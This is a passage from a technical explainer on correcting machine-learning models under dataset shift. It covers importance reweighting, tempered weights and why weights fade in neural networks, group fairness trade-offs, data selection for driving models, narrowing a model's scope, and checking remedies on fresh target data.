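| What the diagnosis shows | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Error in the region is no higher than elsewhere | None |
| The two datasets recorded or processed a variable differently | Correct the records and repeat the diagnosis |
| The same inputs go with different labels in the target | Add the missing variable, or train on target labels |
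| Same label rule, good overlap and plenty of source points | Reweight the training loss |
| Same label rule, but few or no source points | Collect data from the region |
| None of these remedies is possible | Exclude the region from the model's stated scope |

Checking for outcome shift comes before reweighting because reweighting can't correct it. In the earlier example, the labels in region C follow a different rule in the target, so putting more weight on C's source points would fit the model more closely to a rule that no longer holds there. A variable that explains the difference can help, as English proficiency did for the income model in Puerto Rico, and so can enough target labels to learn the new rule.

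The choice between reweighting and new data depends on why the error is high. Reweighting only changes how much each error counts in training and adds no information, so it helps when a model has to compromise between regions, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. New data helps when a model was trained on too few examples. In the employment tests by Cai and colleagues, reweighting worked when the source data had too few older people, but new data was necessary when it had none.

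The earlier test of retraining with half of a region's points also gives a rough estimate of how much new data would help. In that example, error in region C was 36% with 225 points and 30% with 450, a fall of one sixth. If the next doubling has the same effect, 450 new points would lower the error to 25% and raise overall target accuracy by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. Doubling again would take 900 more points and add only about 1.25 percentage points.

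### Lighter weights for training

Full importance weights give an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's loss on the target. But when a model is fitted to a limited sample, a few heavily weighted points can dominate the result. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best compromise for a linear regression on two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant. If a group's shares of the source and target are p and q, its share of the weighted training data should be

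(q + ηp) / (1 + η), where η = σ²k / (n g² p(1 − p))

Here σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of source points and g is the difference between the groups. With little data, η is large and the best share is close to p, but with unlimited data the best share is q, the share given by full importance weights.

Region C has p = 5% and q = 30%, so its importance weight is 6. If σ and g are both 1 and the model has 50 coefficients, the best share is 27% (a weight of 5.5) with 9,000 source points and 17% (a weight of 3.3) with 900.

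Tempered weights apply the same idea when there is no such formula. They replace w with w^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the three-region example:

| λ | Region C's share of weighted source | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7,710 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 5,800 |
| 1 | 30% | 3,770 |

The best λ depends on things an analyst rarely knows, such as the noise in the labels and how badly the model's form fits. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) therefore fit a linear model for each λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and average the models instead of choosing one. They set each model's share to keep predictions close to those of the fully weighted model, with a penalty for variance. They prove that if the model's form is wrong, the result is, with enough data, as good as the best possible average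 of these models. If the form is right, a stronger penalty moves nearly all of the average to models with little or no weighting. The proofs assume that the importance weights have an upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on US birth records, using 50 to 200 births from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. Full weighting did worst at every sample size, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely helped. Averaging did best. The differences in error were at most a few thousandths of a squared kilogram, and such small samples favour light weighting, so the test does not show that full weights are a bad choice for a source dataset of 9,000.

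### Why the weights fade in neural networks

Reweighting helps only if the weights affect the trained model, and in neural networks they may not. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with importance weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different importance weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

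The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, explains why:

1. When the model's score favours the right class by a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m).
2. Multiplying it by a weight gives w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5.
3. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing.
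4. A reduction of 5.5 is more than half of a margin of 10, but about half a percent of a margin of 1,000.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a version of this for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the boundary with the widest gap between them, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how fast it converges. But the paper's upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound at a thousand steps is halved only at a million. If the classes overlap, the weights still affect the final boundary.

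The effect of the weights can also fade slowly. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, and its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and the weights still matter at that point.

### Keeping the effect

Stopping training early is one way to preserve the effect of reweighting. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183, whereas with weights it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, distinctions between rare classes take about √10 (3.2) times as long to learn when the imbalance is tenfold.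 Weights with λ = 0.5 cancel this delay exactly, but they don't change the end state. The model leaves out the input data, so it describes how fast a network fits its training examples, not how well it predicts new ones.

Regularisation can also help the weights take effect. In the cat and dog experiment, an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored part of the weights' effect by keeping the margins from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) likewise found that the effect fades on the same image collection, and that weights work better with more regularisation. The drawback, as Byrd and Lipton point out, is that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as the weights. Discarding examples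 from one class did change the predictions, but it wastes data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, change the loss instead. If the loss for a large margin m is 1/m, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, however large the margin grows. In tests on images, accuracy was up to 9% better with this kind of loss than with weighted cross-entropy. Based on their theory, they recommend weights near the cube of the class imbalance, or about 1,000 for a tenfold imbalance.

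Retraining only the last layer of a large network takes less compute than retraining all of it, but that layer often has too few parameters to fit every example. For this situation, *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) calculates the weight that gives two classes equal error. If 20% of the examples belong to the rare class and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 80/20 = 4, but the weight that equalizes the errors is 7. With 2.5 or fewer examples per parameter, no weight equalizes them. In one of the paper's simulated settings, its formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class with the equalizing weight, against 9.1% after discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size.

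The recommended exponents thus range from below 1 to 3, depending on the model, the loss and the goal, so an analyst has to tune the strength of the weights. Holstege and colleagues have a sound method for this. They train with adjustable weights, then compare the results on held-out source data using the full importance weights. On image and text tasks with last-layer retraining, this generally improved both average and worst-group accuracy, with the largest gains when data was scarce.

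### Worst group against average

Even weights that keep their effect have a drawback. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, study linear models with more parameters than examples. Their weights set how large a margin the model must reach on each example instead of multiplying the loss, so training cannot cancel them.

The study's data contain a misleading feature that agrees with the label in the majority group and contradicts it in the minority. When this feature is as strong as the genuine one, each group's error falls exponentially with a quantity that depends on its size and weight. The formulas give these values, up to a common factor, for 190 majority and 10 minority examples:

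| Weights | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| Inverse to group size | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The weights multiply the minority's value by 19 and divide the majority's by 19. Average accuracy may fall noticeably unless the majority was already almost free of errors. An ordinary L2 penalty changes only the constants in the formula, not the trade-off. In a simulation with the same group sizes, increasing the minority's weight beyond the inverse of its share made the majority the worse-off group.

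### When reweighting moves errors between groups

Such a transfer can be invisible in overall accuracy. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular method for making predictions fairer by weighting each combination of group and outcome so that the outcome is equally common in every group. These are importance weights for an imaginary target where the groups do not differ in this respect.

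The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets in which the groups differed. In one setting, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had an illness. The minority made up a fifth of the population, so the overall rate was 10.7%, and ill people in the minority got a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79. Weighting increased the share of ill people in the minority that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups' shares of missed cases narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

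With a decision tree, weighting reversed the gap in missed cases and widened it from 0.3 points to 4.3 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six types of model in every setting, because fewer errors elsewhere offset the extra missed cases.

The labels in these simulations were correct. If doctors underdiagnose a group, though, its recorded rate is too low, and weights that raise its predicted risk may correct a real error. Either way, someone has chosen the population the weights are meant to represent, and an analyst should check that the model will serve that population. Ionescu and colleagues recommend comparing error rates by group before and after weighting.

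### Selecting data that resembles the target

When a region has too few source points, the analyst may not have to collect new ones from scratch. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, have far more recordings than they can train on. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, select from such a pool using unlabelled recordings from the target:

1. AI models describe each target recording and break the description into simple statements, such as "a pedestrian crosses the street". They merge statements with the same meaning.
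2. The frequencies of these statements describe the target.
3. An algorithm builds the training set one recording at a time, always adding the one that brings its frequencies closest to the target's.

TTCov measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so in effect it changes the data to bring the statements' importance weights close to 1.

The table shows driving scores on a set of difficult scenes, where higher is better. Sizes are relative to a training set that people had selected by hand, which scored 24.7:

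| Selection method | Half the size | Same size | 1.5 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.0 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Coreset (varied recordings) | 20.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| SSE (few repeated scenes) | 18.4 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| TTCov | 20.6 | 24.4 | 26.4 |

TTCov nearly matched the hand-picked set and clearly beat random selection, but it led the better of the other two methods by at most 0.8 points, and Coreset did slightly better at half the size. TTCov's lead was larger when the target was a single city. With Pittsburgh as the target, it scored 20.2 and the others about 15.7. After the team added recordings for Las Vegas, TTCov scored 38.1 there, and the next best method scored 31.2.

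The training set closest to the target had a divergence of 0.15 and scored 24.4. Giving extra emphasis to rare statements increased the divergence to 0.21 but raised the score to 26.2. Chang and colleagues used the same scenes to guide the selection and test the result, so the gain on new scenes from the same cities may be smaller. They acknowledge that the method can't find cases missing from both the target sample and the language model's knowledge. It also can't select recordings that the pool doesn't contain.

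### Narrowing the scope

If the analyst can neither collect data from a region nor learn its label rule, they have to exclude it from the model's scope. The exclusion must rely on information available at prediction time, such as "not for patients over 40 with fewer than three recorded visits". ROOT can suggest a short description of the region, although some of the groups it drops have weights near 1. If a region is hard to describe, the software can withhold a prediction when an input is too far from every source point.

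The scope statement should also include the share of the target that is left out. Without region C, the model in the three-region example has an expected accuracy of 92.9%, but only for 70% of the target. The other 30% of patients still need a decision from a doctor or another model. If the software keeps making predictions for them, narrowing the stated scope doesn't change their care.

### Checking the remedy on fresh target data

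To find out whether a remedy worked, an analyst should measure the model's error in each region on labelled target data that nobody has used to estimate weights, choose regions, tune λ or select training data. Recalculating the weights doesn't show whether the error fell. Adding about 3,200 source points from region C would lower its weight to 1 regardless of what the model learned from them, and would raise region B's weight from 1.2 to 1.6.

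Testing the old and new models on the same points makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model gets 120 of 400 fresh points in region C wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong, an improvement of 5 percentage points. If the models were tested on separate samples of 400, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points and the improvement could be luck. On the same sample, only the points that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference in error rate. If the new model corrects 36 errors and makes 16 new ones, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the improvement is probably real.

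Networks trained from different random starting points also make different predictions, so each version is worth training several times. If the remedy was new data, a second comparison should use a model trained with the same number of new points chosen at random. This comparison shows whether the choice of region mattered or any extra data would have worked as well.

The analyst should check the other regions in the same way. If accuracy rises by 5 points in region C but falls by 4 in region A, overall target accuracy changes by 0.30 × 5 − 0.40 × 4 = −0.1 points. For a medical model, the analyst should count missed cases and false alarms separately in each region, since accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls. If the error in region C has not fallen, the analyst should repeat the diagnosis before trying a larger weight, which can't fix noisy labels or an outcome shift.
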